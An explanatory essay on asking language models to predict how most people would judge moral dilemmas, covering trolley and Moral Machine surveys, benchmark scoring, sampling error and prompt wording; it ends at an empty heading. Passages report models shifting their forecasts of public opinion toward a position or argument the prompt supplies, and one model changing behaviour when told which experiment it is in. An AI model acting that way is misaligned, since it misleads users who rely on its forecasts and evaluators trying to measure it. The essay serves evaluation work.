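# Asking language models how most people would judge a moral dilemma

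## What is being asked, and why evaluators ask it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Researchers who study how these models handle moral questions often give them dilemmas, which are short cases where every option has a serious drawback or breaks a rule people care about. They can ask the model which option is right, or which option most people would call right. To answer the second question, the model has to predict human opinion, and its prediction is accurate if it matches what people think, regardless of which option is right.

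The best-known dilemmas belong to the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander is standing beside a large man on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both versions, one death would save five people, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man. Counting lives therefore predicts most people's judgement in the switch version but not in the footbridge version.

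### Four questions about one lever

An evaluator can put at least four questions to a model about the switch case.

| Wording | Kind of question | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to pull the lever? | Own-view question | An argument in ethics |
| What would you do? | Own-view question | The model's conduct in a comparable situation, if anyone can arrange one |
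| Would most people judge it permissible to pull the lever? | Majority question | People's recorded judgements |
| Would most people pull the lever? | Behaviour question | Records of what people did |

An own-view question asks the model for its own verdict, or for what it would do. "View" here means the position that the model's text expresses, and implies nothing about what lies behind the text. "What would you do?" is an odd question for a chat program, which has never had to decide whether to pull a lever. Its answer is more text, which is weak evidence of how it would act.

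The majority question and the behaviour question are easy to confuse because both are about people. In 2017 Michael Stevens, who makes the Vsauce videos, put seven people one at a time into what they believed was a working train-switching station and showed them footage of a train heading towards five workers. Five of the seven did not pull the lever. Seven people are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate a common gap between judgment and action, in which someone sincerely thinks a bystander ought to pull the lever and then freezes in front of it. A model that predicted "most people would pull it" because pulling it is popular in surveys would have answered the majority question instead of the behaviour question.

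Models' answers show the same gap between what is right and what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 432 variants of a whistleblowing case, in which the crime ranged from minor to grave and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Each variant was tested with three different endings: "Is it right to report it", "Do people report it" and "Do you report it". For the question about what is right, the median share of "yes" was above 0.9 for every model. For the question about what people do, the share was much lower and varied widely with the severity of the crime and the closeness of the culprit. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were close to their answers about what is right. When the culprit was a burglar and the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered "yes" on whether reporting is right,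 citing justice, and "no" on whether people report, citing loyalty.

So models can give different answers about what is right and what happens. None of the three endings is about whether most people would *judge* it right to report the friend, and the answer to that question could differ from the other two. A person may think that reporting a friend is a betrayal, suppose that most others would call it a duty, and expect hardly anyone to do it.

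Social psychologists have terms for part of this. A descriptive norm is what people typically do, and an injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* classifies "Is it right to report it" as a question about injunctive norms, which is a loose fit because the prompt doesn't ask what any community approves of. The paper's check against human answers has a similar problem. To validate the models' predictions of behaviour, the researchers had four annotators mark whether the crime in each of 80 scenarios *should* be reported. Those marks are judgements of what is right, so they cannot confirm predictions of what people would do. They would, however, have made a small human reference (the set of human answers with which a model's answers are compared) for a majority question.

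### How a model comes to have an answer

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. That text contains a lot about what people condemn and excuse, in novels, advice columns and court reports, and also in published results of trolley surveys. A model may therefore give the majority's answer to the switch case because it has learned something general about human judgement, or because the survey result appeared many times in its training text.

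Developers then post-train the model, commonly on examples of good replies and ratings of its output. This shapes how the model answers and what views it expresses. For instance, a developer can train a model to lay out several positions on a moral controversy without endorsing any of them.

The prompt is the final text the evaluator gives the model, including the dilemma, the question, and any instructions about the form of the reply. Dropping the words "would most people say" changes the question from one about the majority's view to one about the model's own view, yet the results file may look exactly the same.

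### Early versions in BIG-bench

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022, was an early source of such questions. Its task list includes moral_permissibility, described as "Evaluate if AI makes moral permissibility judgments similar to human". An evaluator could measure this similarity by asking a model to predict people's judgments, or by asking for its own verdict and counting how often it agrees with theirs.

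BIG-bench's causal judgement task is more explicit. In the copy of its items on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, each story follows the line "How would a typical person answer each of the following questions about causation?" The model then chooses yes or no. Although the line mentions only causation, many of the items concern intention, and some involve morality. In one, a hunter shoots a deer knowing that the noise will scare off an eagle. In another, a sniper shoots an enemy commander knowing that the noise will alert the other soldiers. Neither man cares at all about this side effect. According to the graded answers, the hunter did not intentionally scare the eagle, but the sniper did intentionally alert the soldiers. The two stories have nearly the same structure, so a model that applied one definition of "intentionally" evenly to both would get one wrong, while a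 model that knew how people use the word could get both right.

The answers that models are graded against come from experiments on human participants. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the task's makers reduced the participants' votes to a single yes or no. A 51 to 49 split therefore counts the same as a unanimous vote, which matters when interpreting any score. It may also explain an inconsistency between two of the items. Both tell the same story about a hedgehog who takes a pencil without having heard that hedgehogs may not, except that the hedgehog "does not know" about the rule in one and "did not know" in the other. According to the labels, the typical person thinks the hedgehog caused the resulting shortage in the second version but not in the first. The change of tense is unlikely to have reversed most people's judgment.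 More plausibly, the vote was close and fell on different sides in two groups of participants.

Reducing votes to labels also explains a human score that otherwise looks strange. Human raters averaged 69.6 per cent on the task, while the best of them reached 100. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants answer yes to an item. The label is then yes, and a participant drawn at random who answers for herself will match it 60 per cent of the time. Over a whole test, if $p_i$ is the share of people on the larger side of item $i$, the expected score of such a person is

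$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i ,$$

which is just the average size of the majority. If the raters behaved roughly like this, a score near 70 per cent points to majorities averaging about 70 to 30. Somebody who knew which way each vote had gone would score 100, however close the votes were. A model can therefore beat the average person at this task without judging causes or intentions any better than the average person does. In the same 2025 paper, every model tested did beat that average once the researchers had added their own reasoning procedure.

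The first scores were poor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two DeepMind models, Gopher and the smaller Chinchilla, which had trained on four times as much text. On moral_permissibility, Gopher scored 55.1 per cent and Chinchilla 57.3. On causal judgement, they scored 50.8 and 57.4. That task offers only yes and no as answers, so Gopher did about as well as random guessing. Chinchilla's advantage on the moral task was about 2 points, compared with nearly 11 on average across all 62 BIG-bench tasks in the comparison (65.1 against 54.4). Both models date from before chat assistants were common, and their scores are not evidence about systems in use in 2026.

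Of the two tasks, only causal judgement stayed in use for long. Suzgun and colleagues included it in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks from the original collection, and left moral_permissibility out. In BIG-Bench Hard, the task is to "determine how a typical person would answer a causal question about the story", according to the description reproduced in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

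By early 2025 the strongest models scored above 90 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced every task with a harder one. Its causal judgement task draws partly on stories from *MoCa* (2023), a set built from 24 cognitive science papers in which changing a few words shifts people's judgements a great deal. The best model tested scored 54.5 per cent on this task, against 38 for random guessing. Models classed as specialised for reasoning did far better than general-purpose ones on counting and arithmetic, but had almost no advantage here. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, both scored 54.0. These scores are a limited measure of how well models predict people's judgements, because the task mixes judgements about stories with questions about necessary and sufficient causes, and the models are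 now well out of date. They do suggest that longer reasoning, which helps a great deal when the answer can be derived, may help less when the answer is a fact about how people talk and judge.

### Why ask about most people at all

The plainest reason is that somebody can mark the answer. An evaluator who wants to grade "Is it permissible to push the man?" must first decide whether it is, and moral philosophers have argued over cases like this for more than half a century. An evaluator who asks what most people would judge needs a set of human answers, and can leave the philosophy unsettled. The difficulty does not vanish, since someone still has to choose whose answers to use and how to treat a close vote. But these are problems that survey researchers know how to work on. (The moral scenarios in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, are another attempt to get gradable answers about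 right and wrong, with a wording of their own.)

Evaluators also ask how most people would judge a dilemma because some models won't give a verdict of their own. Post-training can leave a chat assistant disposed to answer "Is it permissible?" with a survey of ethical theories and no verdict, which gives the evaluator nothing to score. The same assistant may say plainly that most people would pull the lever, because it can report an opinion without holding it. But an evaluator who gets an answer only to the majority question has learned nothing about the model's own verdict, and should not present the answer as that verdict.

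The question also tests useful knowledge. A program that drafts letters, advises customers or takes part in a group's decisions will do these things badly if it cannot foresee what people will find offensive or unfair, even when those people are mistaken. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) listed moral_permissibility under both social reasoning and reading comprehension. Both categories fit, which makes a low score harder to interpret. A model may fail because it misjudged people's views or because it misread who was on which track in a trolley problem.

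### Two ways to misread the answer

Someone may mistake a forecast of people's judgments for a moral verdict. "Most people would judge it wrong to push the man" can be accurate even if pushing him is permissible, and majorities have been confidently wrong about more serious matters than trolley problems. Someone who treats the model as a moral oracle, a source whose verdicts one accepts as correct without independent reasons, would conclude from the forecast that pushing the man is wrong.

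A description of what most people think is easily mistaken for a claim about what is right. Delphi, a research system from 2021, learned from crowd workers' judgements and returned short verdicts such as "it's wrong" on whatever situation a visitor typed in. Critics objected that it blurred the line between describing what people think and prescribing what they ought to do. Asking how most people would judge a dilemma at least makes it explicit that the answer describes a majority view, provided that whoever passes on the answer keeps the words "most people".

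The other misreading is to treat the forecast as a poll. A pollster draws a sample from a defined population, and the sample size limits how far chance alone is likely to have moved the result. A model answering a majority question samples no people. Asking it the question a thousand times produces a thousand outputs from one program, and the narrow margin of error calculated from them would measure the program's consistency. An evaluator has to compare the model's answers with human answers to find out whether "most people" corresponds to any actual people. Even then, a good match on the much-discussed switch case is weak evidence that the model's forecast is accurate for a dilemma that no survey has covered.

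## Choosing the human answers to compare with

To check a claim about "most people", an evaluator must first decide which people it is about. A comparison with collected or borrowed human answers also depends on when they were collected, how people were recruited, the exact question, the permitted answers, and how large a share counts as a verdict. Changing any of these can change the majority answer to the same dilemma. The trolley problem is a good example because so many people have answered it under different conditions.

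### Which people, and when

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people to three versions of the problem: the switch, footbridge and loop cases. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five workers, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on that track. That person's body saves the five, as the large man's does in the footbridge case, but nobody has to push anyone. Participants answered all three in random order and in one of ten languages, and the researchers kept only countries with at least 200 complete sets of answers.

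Averaged over the countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. Americans were among the most willing of the Western participants to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia, so a survey that compares only the United States with China or Japan will exaggerate the difference between West and East. The gap between the loop and footbridge cases also varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, the opposite of what one would expect from noise.

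The ranking of the three cases therefore seems to hold almost anywhere, but the majority verdict on the footbridge case varies between countries. Approval of pushing the man averaged 51 per cent, with most participants approving in some countries and disapproving in others. The usual summary of the trolley literature, that most people reject pushing him, is true of some populations and periods. Awad and colleagues cite earlier research in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices rose over several decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. An evaluator who grades a model against a survey from the early 2000s may be comparing it with the opinions of an older generation.

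The 51 per cent may also partly reflect who took part. Participants were volunteers who came through a popular website. Of the about 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. They also leaned to the left and were not very religious. A skew like this can reverse a close result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 54 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women would approve of pushing the man. Approval would then be 48 per cent in a population with equal numbers of men and women, but 51 per cent in a sample that was three-quarters men.

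*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is another large study, with a different skew. It collected answers from 27,502 people through 140 laboratories in 45 countries, and many of the laboratories used university participant pools. About 65 per cent of participants were women, and the mean age was 26. If the two studies agreed on a case, that would be some reassurance that the result did not depend on the balance of men and women, but it would be very little evidence of how people over sixty judge the case.

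Both studies also reached people through the internet or universities. *Small-scale utilitarianism* is a useful check on guesses about everybody else. It put trolley problems to a horticultural population in Nicaragua and reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several.

Researchers narrow the population again when they decide whose answers to discard. Bago and colleagues planned their main analysis without anyone who failed an attention check, found the material confusing, or already knew dilemmas of this kind. These and a few other rules removed 80.6 per cent of the participants. Such exclusions make sense for psychologists who want unrehearsed reactions, but an evaluator who applied them would be measuring something like the majority view among attentive people who don't know the trolley problem. To find out what most people think, it would usually be better to start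 from the full data, which the researchers have published. When they repeated their tests with nobody excluded, most of their conclusions stayed the same.

### What the researchers asked

Awad and colleagues asked, "What should the man in blue do?" Bago and colleagues asked whether the action was morally acceptable, yes or no, and then how acceptable it was on a scale from 1 to 9. These wordings are not interchangeable, but both studies asked participants for their own verdicts and found the majority by counting. Neither study included a language model.

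*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes a case in which a trolley is heading towards one worker and John can divert it towards another. The question is whether it is "morally acceptable" for him to throw the switch. A person could reasonably answer yes, because the outcome is no worse, and still deny that John *should* do it. If an evaluator asks a model what most people would find permissible but grades the answer against replies to a "should" question, some of the errors will result from the mismatch between the two questions.

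Bago and colleagues tested whether people judge a sacrifice more harshly when the agent uses personal force, meaning his own physical effort, and whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. To test the effect of force, they compared two footbridge cases, one where the agent pushes the victim with a pole and one where he uses a switch. Participants rated the sacrifice as less acceptable with the pole in all three groups of countries, which the study labels Western, Southern and Eastern. The evidence that force matters more when the death is the means was strong in the Western group and inconclusive in the Eastern group. In the Southern group, it was strong only when the analysis included people familiar with such dilemmas.

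These results concern average ratings. If the average falls from 8 to 7, nearly everyone may still find the action acceptable, while a smaller fall near the middle of the scale could reverse the majority. As they had announced in advance, the researchers analysed only the ratings, so an evaluator who needs a response distribution has to count the yes-or-no answers in the published data. The ratings can still be used to test whether a model's forecasts move in the same direction as people's judgements when only the use of force changes.

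### Which answers people could choose

The trolley study of 42 countries was a side project of a much larger one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website that opened in June 2016. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million. Each visitor saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and clicked on one of two outcomes in answer to "What should the self-driving car do?" The cases varied nine factors:

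- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

For each factor, the researchers estimated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. For age, the estimate was

$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49 .$$

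In a case that sets young against old, one group lives and the other dies, so their probabilities of being spared add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

An average over many cases does not show what most people would choose in any one of them. The website drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so on average it collected fewer than two decisions for each. Researchers who put Moral Machine cases to language models therefore cannot use the dataset to find out how opinion divides on a particular crash.

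The pooled result also doesn't describe the world's population. The 130 countries compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, and a pooled figure gives most weight to the countries with the most respondents. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group of countries than elsewhere, and strongest in the Southern group. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was self-selected, and warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". But they also note that differences between countries correlate with known cultural and economic differences. This is decent evidence that the data can rank countries, but weaker evidence that any particular percentage is right.

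A more basic objection concerns the site's two-outcome format, which made visitors choose whom the car would kill and gave them no button for saying that it should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have that option. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version made participants choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other added a third answer, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

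When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the extra option probably explains the difference.

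In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the wording made the third answer too attractive, because only the first two answers contain the word "kill". An answer saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as correctly, and fewer people would choose it.

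Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). But as Awad and colleagues point out, on half of the questions support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The most popular answer to the question about obeying the law also changed, with 53.1 per cent now preferring to spare people who obey it over people who break it. Some of the drop may come from the different sample, since the first study balanced its participants by age, sex and ethnicity, while the second used whoever signed up on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

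The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could use after making 13 decisions. Each factor had its own slider, for example between a baby and an elderly person, and visitors could leave it in the middle to express indifference. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, but not for age, obeying the law, the number of lives, or humans versus pets. The slider answers clearly contradicted the earlier decisions only on social status. Visitors had tended to spare high-status characters, but on the slider they most often chose equality.

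Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the 13 forced choices, which may also have biased answers toward those choices. The pattern was similar, though, when the researchers counted only sliders that users had moved. The two teams disagree less about sex than the tone of their exchange suggests, because both found that equality was the most common answer once people could express it. They do disagree about age. The studies differ in sample, wording and format, so we can't tell from these data which of the three is responsible.

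An evaluator therefore needs to give the model the same answer options that people had. "Most people would save the women" and "most people would treat both equally" can both be accurate forecasts, the first for a survey that forced a choice and the second for one that allowed equal treatment as an answer. If the human answers come from a forced choice, a model that gives the second forecast will lose marks even though it correctly describes what people want.

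### Where the answers come from

Most evaluators use an existing dataset rather than run their own survey. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 such datasets and separates the scenario, which describes the case, from the label, which records the judgement. For a human reference, the source of the label matters most. A philosopher, a novelist or a language model can write the scenario, provided that suitable people judge it. If a language model supplied the label, an evaluator who uses it is comparing one model with another.

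| Source of labels | Who answers | Useful for | Weakness as evidence about most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | People who do small paid tasks online | Many answers to an exact question, quickly | Whoever signs up, unless the researchers balance the sample |
| Web forums | Readers who choose to vote or comment | Judgements on everyday conflicts, in large numbers | A narrow group of users, who also pick which cases to judge |
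| Experts | A few philosophers, psychologists or computer scientists | Applying a stated moral theory with care | Few people, with unusual training |
| Representative surveys | People whom researchers select to match a population | Estimating shares of opinion in a named population | High cost, so usually few dilemmas |

The forum that dataset builders use most is a section of Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Anonymity may make the voters more candid. But Clausen and colleagues cite research that describes Reddit's users as mainly young men in North America, so a vote there is a poor stand-in for "most people" without further qualification. They also found that the great majority of the datasets trace back to three collections, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which relied mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers. A model that does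 well on five datasets may therefore have matched the answers of much the same group of people each time.

Experts are the right reference if the evaluator wants to know whether a model applies a theory correctly, or asks what most moral philosophers would say, but not if the question is about the public. Representative surveys are the best match for a question that names a country, and some exist for the trolley problem. Awad and colleagues cite one that put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia. The Chinese participants accepted the sacrifice least often in all three cases.

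Online panels with quotas fall in between. Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people this way for their first study. They got only 328 Americans over 58, where the quota called for 467, and then excluded 647 people who had failed attention checks. They call the sample "quasi-representative", which is fair, and it is a good deal better than what most evaluators use.

### How many answers, and how large a majority

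Even a random sample can show the wrong majority by chance. Three invented dilemmas illustrate this. Each has only two answers, "permissible" and "not permissible", and the shares given are for the whole population.

| Dilemma | Share answering "permissible" | Majority verdict | Chance that 25 random respondents show the opposite majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | Permissible | Below 0.01% |
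| B | 58% | Permissible | About 21% |
| C | 35% | Not permissible | About 6% |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when respondents answer independently. For dilemma B, the sample shows the wrong majority if 12 or fewer of the 25 answer "permissible":

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{25}{k}\,0.58^{k}\,0.42^{25-k}\approx 0.21 .$$

So about one sample in five would lead an evaluator to mark a correct forecast as wrong. Samples of this size are not unusual. The MoCa stories, for example, have 25 answers each. With 400 respondents, the chance of this error falls below one in a thousand.

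In practice, the evaluator knows only the share in the sample, $\hat p$, and estimates how far it may lie from the population's share. The usual 95 per cent interval for $n$ respondents is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

Over many repeated samples, 95 per cent confidence intervals contain the true share about 95 per cent of the time. If 58 per cent of the sample choose B, the interval is about 53 to 63 per cent with 400 respondents and about 39 to 77 per cent with 25. The smaller sample is compatible with a clear majority for either answer.

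The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the population, so it doesn't correct for self-selection. The Moral Machine's estimate for age has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.0008, which is extremely precise for the people who visited the website. Ten times as many visitors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without making it more representative of the population.

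Dilemma B would remain contested even if the evaluator surveyed enough people to be nearly certain that 58 per cent call the act permissible and 42 per cent disagree. Whether it has a "majority answer" worth grading depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. If any share above half counts, all three dilemmas have a majority answer. If the larger side needs 60 per cent, only A and C have one, and if it needs 75 per cent, only A does. The sample may also be too small to apply the threshold. With 400 respondents, B's interval runs from 53 to 63 per cent, which is enough to show that a majority exists but not whether it reaches 60 per cent. The evaluator should fix the threshold before looking at the model's answers, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that excludes the dilemmas the model got wrong.

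## Wording the question so that it asks for the majority view

A majority question has to tell the model which human answers to predict. Here are two prompts about the switch case, the second based on an invented survey:

> In the famous trolley problem, would most people save the five?

> In 2025, a polling company presented the case below to a random sample of adults living in the United States. [The full text of the case follows.] The company asked, "Is it morally acceptable for the bystander to pull the lever?" Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Which answer did the most respondents choose? Predict their answers, and do not give your own view. Reply only with "yes", "no" or "not sure".

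| Part of the prompt | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "Most people", anywhere | Adults living in the United States |
| Date | None | 2025 |
| Case | The name of a whole family of cases | The text that respondents read |
| Question | What people would do | What people judge acceptable, in the survey's own words |
| Options | None given | The three that respondents had |
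| Answer format | Open | One of three fixed replies |

The short prompt actually asks what people would do. It also describes the choice by its benefit ("save the five") and leaves out the man on the side track.

The prompt should name the population that supplied the human answers. If those answers came from website volunteers who were mostly young men with degrees, as in the trolley study of 42 countries, the prompt should describe those volunteers, or the evaluator should reweight the data to match the general public. Otherwise a model can lose marks even when it correctly predicts the views of the group named in the prompt.

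Leaving the experiment's name out of the prompt is a sensible precaution. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, re-ran classic psychology experiments on language models, with and without telling the model which experiment it was in. One was Solomon Asch's test of conformity, where several people give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but did so 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt named Asch. Not every model reacts to the name, since two Llama models hardly ever followed the group either way. But the trolley problem is at least as famous as Asch's experiment, and naming it may lead a model to recite the textbook result instead of forecasting how most people would judge the case.

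The answer a model gives as the majority view can depend on the answer format, so an evaluator who reports that answer should also report the format. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models to predict how particular groups would answer survey questions. They recorded each prediction both as the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability and as the option with the largest share when the model wrote out percentages (stated proportions, which the next section covers). On questions from the World Values Survey, the two methods gave different top answers 37 per cent of the time, averaged over three models.

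### Do models keep the majority's view apart from their own?

A well-worded question about the majority view is of little use if the model answers with its own view. The most direct test is to ask the model for both its own view and the majority view on the same items, then compare the answers.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models two questions about each of 4,407 short statements: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most people would agree with this statement?" They asked each question in a separate chat session so that neither answer could influence the other. They compared the models with 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk, who had each answered the same two questions about 50 statements. Each statement had 23 raters on average, and the majority view was the answer that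 at least half of them gave to the first question. This is the right measure for a majority question because it counts what people think, not what they suppose others think.

The models' two answers differed only about 10 per cent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of the 21 people who rated it did. GPT-3.5's prediction was wrong for "Experience is imperative to run a country". It gave a 95 per cent probability to agreeing with the statement itself but only 40 per cent to saying that most people would agree, and 19 of 22 people agreed.

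Many of these common-sense statements are as uncontroversial as "A ball is round", for which a model ought to give the same answer to both questions. The 10 per cent figure may therefore understate how often a model's answers would diverge on moral dilemmas.

The closest evidence for moral cases comes from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the whistleblowing study, which asked models whether reporting is right, whether people report, and whether the model itself would report. Its 1,296 prompts combined these three questions with four levels of severity, four degrees of closeness, and 27 variations of the crime and its description. For each question and each pairing of severity and closeness, the researchers calculated the share of prompts to which a model answered "yes". These shares averaged above 0.9 for what is right and for what the models would do themselves, but about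 0.5 for what people do.

The reasons models gave also changed with the question. The researchers counted words associated with different moral values, and words about loyalty made up a larger share when the question was what people do. That share was higher the closer the culprit was to the witness.

So these models distinguish what they endorse from what they expect people to do. They could still assume that everyone shares their moral verdict. The study can't show whether they do, because none of its question endings asks for the majority view.

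The pattern was also less regular in the same paper's smaller comparison of four variants of OLMo, a family of open models. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 for rightness and from 0.11 to 0.78 for predicted behaviour. In one variant, the share was higher for whether people would report (0.75) than for whether reporting was right (0.58). In two others, the share for the model's own decisions (0.61 and 0.53) fell between those for rightness (0.77 and 0.84) and predicted behaviour (0.13 and 0.11). The variants differed in size and post-training, so both may affect the gap between the answers. But all four had been post-trained, so the comparison cannot show that post-training creates the gap.

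The small human pilot recorded what annotators thought *should* be reported, so it doesn't test the behaviour predictions. All four annotators agreed on 61 per cent of the 80 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ranking of the cases was the closest to the annotators', with a rank correlation of 0.976, but it also had the largest average error, 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper gives the average error across models as 0.227 in one place and 0.254 in another, and it says both that every prompt ran three times and that every prompt ran once. These discrepancies could hardly account for the large gap between rightness and predicted behaviour, so I would trust that gap, but I would not trust small differences between models.

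### Projecting a view onto other people

People often mistake their own opinion for the common one. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines this bias as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviours. Lee Ross and colleagues first studied it systematically in 1977. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), they tested 504 Stanford undergraduates in three sub-studies. In the first, 320 students each read one of four everyday stories, chose between two options, and estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each. Students who chose an option tended to give it a higher estimate than students who rejected it.

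Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four models the same four stories. In each prompt the model played one of 40 invented students, split evenly between Koreans and European Americans and between men and women. The researchers first let the models choose for themselves, but the choices were too lopsided to compare. GPT-4, for instance, chose to write a term paper alone rather than in a group whichever student it played. So they told the model which option its student had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree.

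The table gives the gap in percentage points. The gap is the first option's estimated popularity when the student was said to have chosen it, minus the estimate when the student was said to have chosen the other. The last column is the unweighted average of the four stories.

| | Term paper: alone or in a group | Supermarket: sign a form or not | Traffic ticket: pay or contest | Space programme: vote for or against | Average |
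|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 13.5 |
| People in 1977 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

The human gaps are all close to 20 points, while the models' gaps range from 0 to 40. Choi and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for every model in three of the four stories, but their 40 students are minor variations on one prompt rather than independent people. Even LLaMA 2's negligible 1-point gap in the supermarket story counts as significant. The size of the gaps is more informative, and it suggests that a model's estimate of public opinion can depend heavily on which side the prompt assigns it.

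A gap isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a student knows how $n$ other students chose, that $k$ of them took the first option, and that she counts her own choice as one more observation. Her estimate of the first option's popularity is $(k+1)/(n+1)$ if she chose it and $k/(n+1)$ if she didn't, so the gap is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}-\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A gap of 20 points is reasonable if she knows about four other students, but it should be 1 point if she knows about 99. A model trained on an enormous amount of text about people ought to be more like the student who knows about 99. The researchers also assigned the choice in this experiment, so it was no evidence of what real students prefer. A shift of 20 or 40 points is therefore hard to defend.

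Still, assigning a choice to an invented student is different from testing whether a model's own view affects its forecasts. The gap may only show that models go along with whatever position the prompt gives them. The stories also come from a well-known experiment, and the models may have learned how participants are supposed to respond. Bose found that such knowledge can matter for conformity, but did not test false consensus. The four models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

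In the second half of the study, Choi and colleagues added reasoning in favour of the assigned choice, and GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story rose from 8.3 to 20.0 points. Reasoning against the choice reversed the gap, to minus 9.5. Even irrelevant text raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1.0 to 37.0. Asking the model to reason before it answered often helped, but not reliably. Having the model reason and then reconsider cut Claude 3's gap from about 25 points to 2.3, but raised GPT-4's from 8.3 to 24.5. A question about the majority view should therefore contain no arguments that the survey's respondents didn't see, and no hint about which answer the user prefers.

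An evaluator can adapt the method to check whether the user's opinion changes the model's forecast of the majority view. The evaluator asks the majority question three times: once plainly, once after telling the model that the user thinks the act is acceptable, and once after telling it that the user thinks the act is wrong. The forecast should be the same each time because the facts about the population don't change.

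### What a gap shows, and what agreement leaves open

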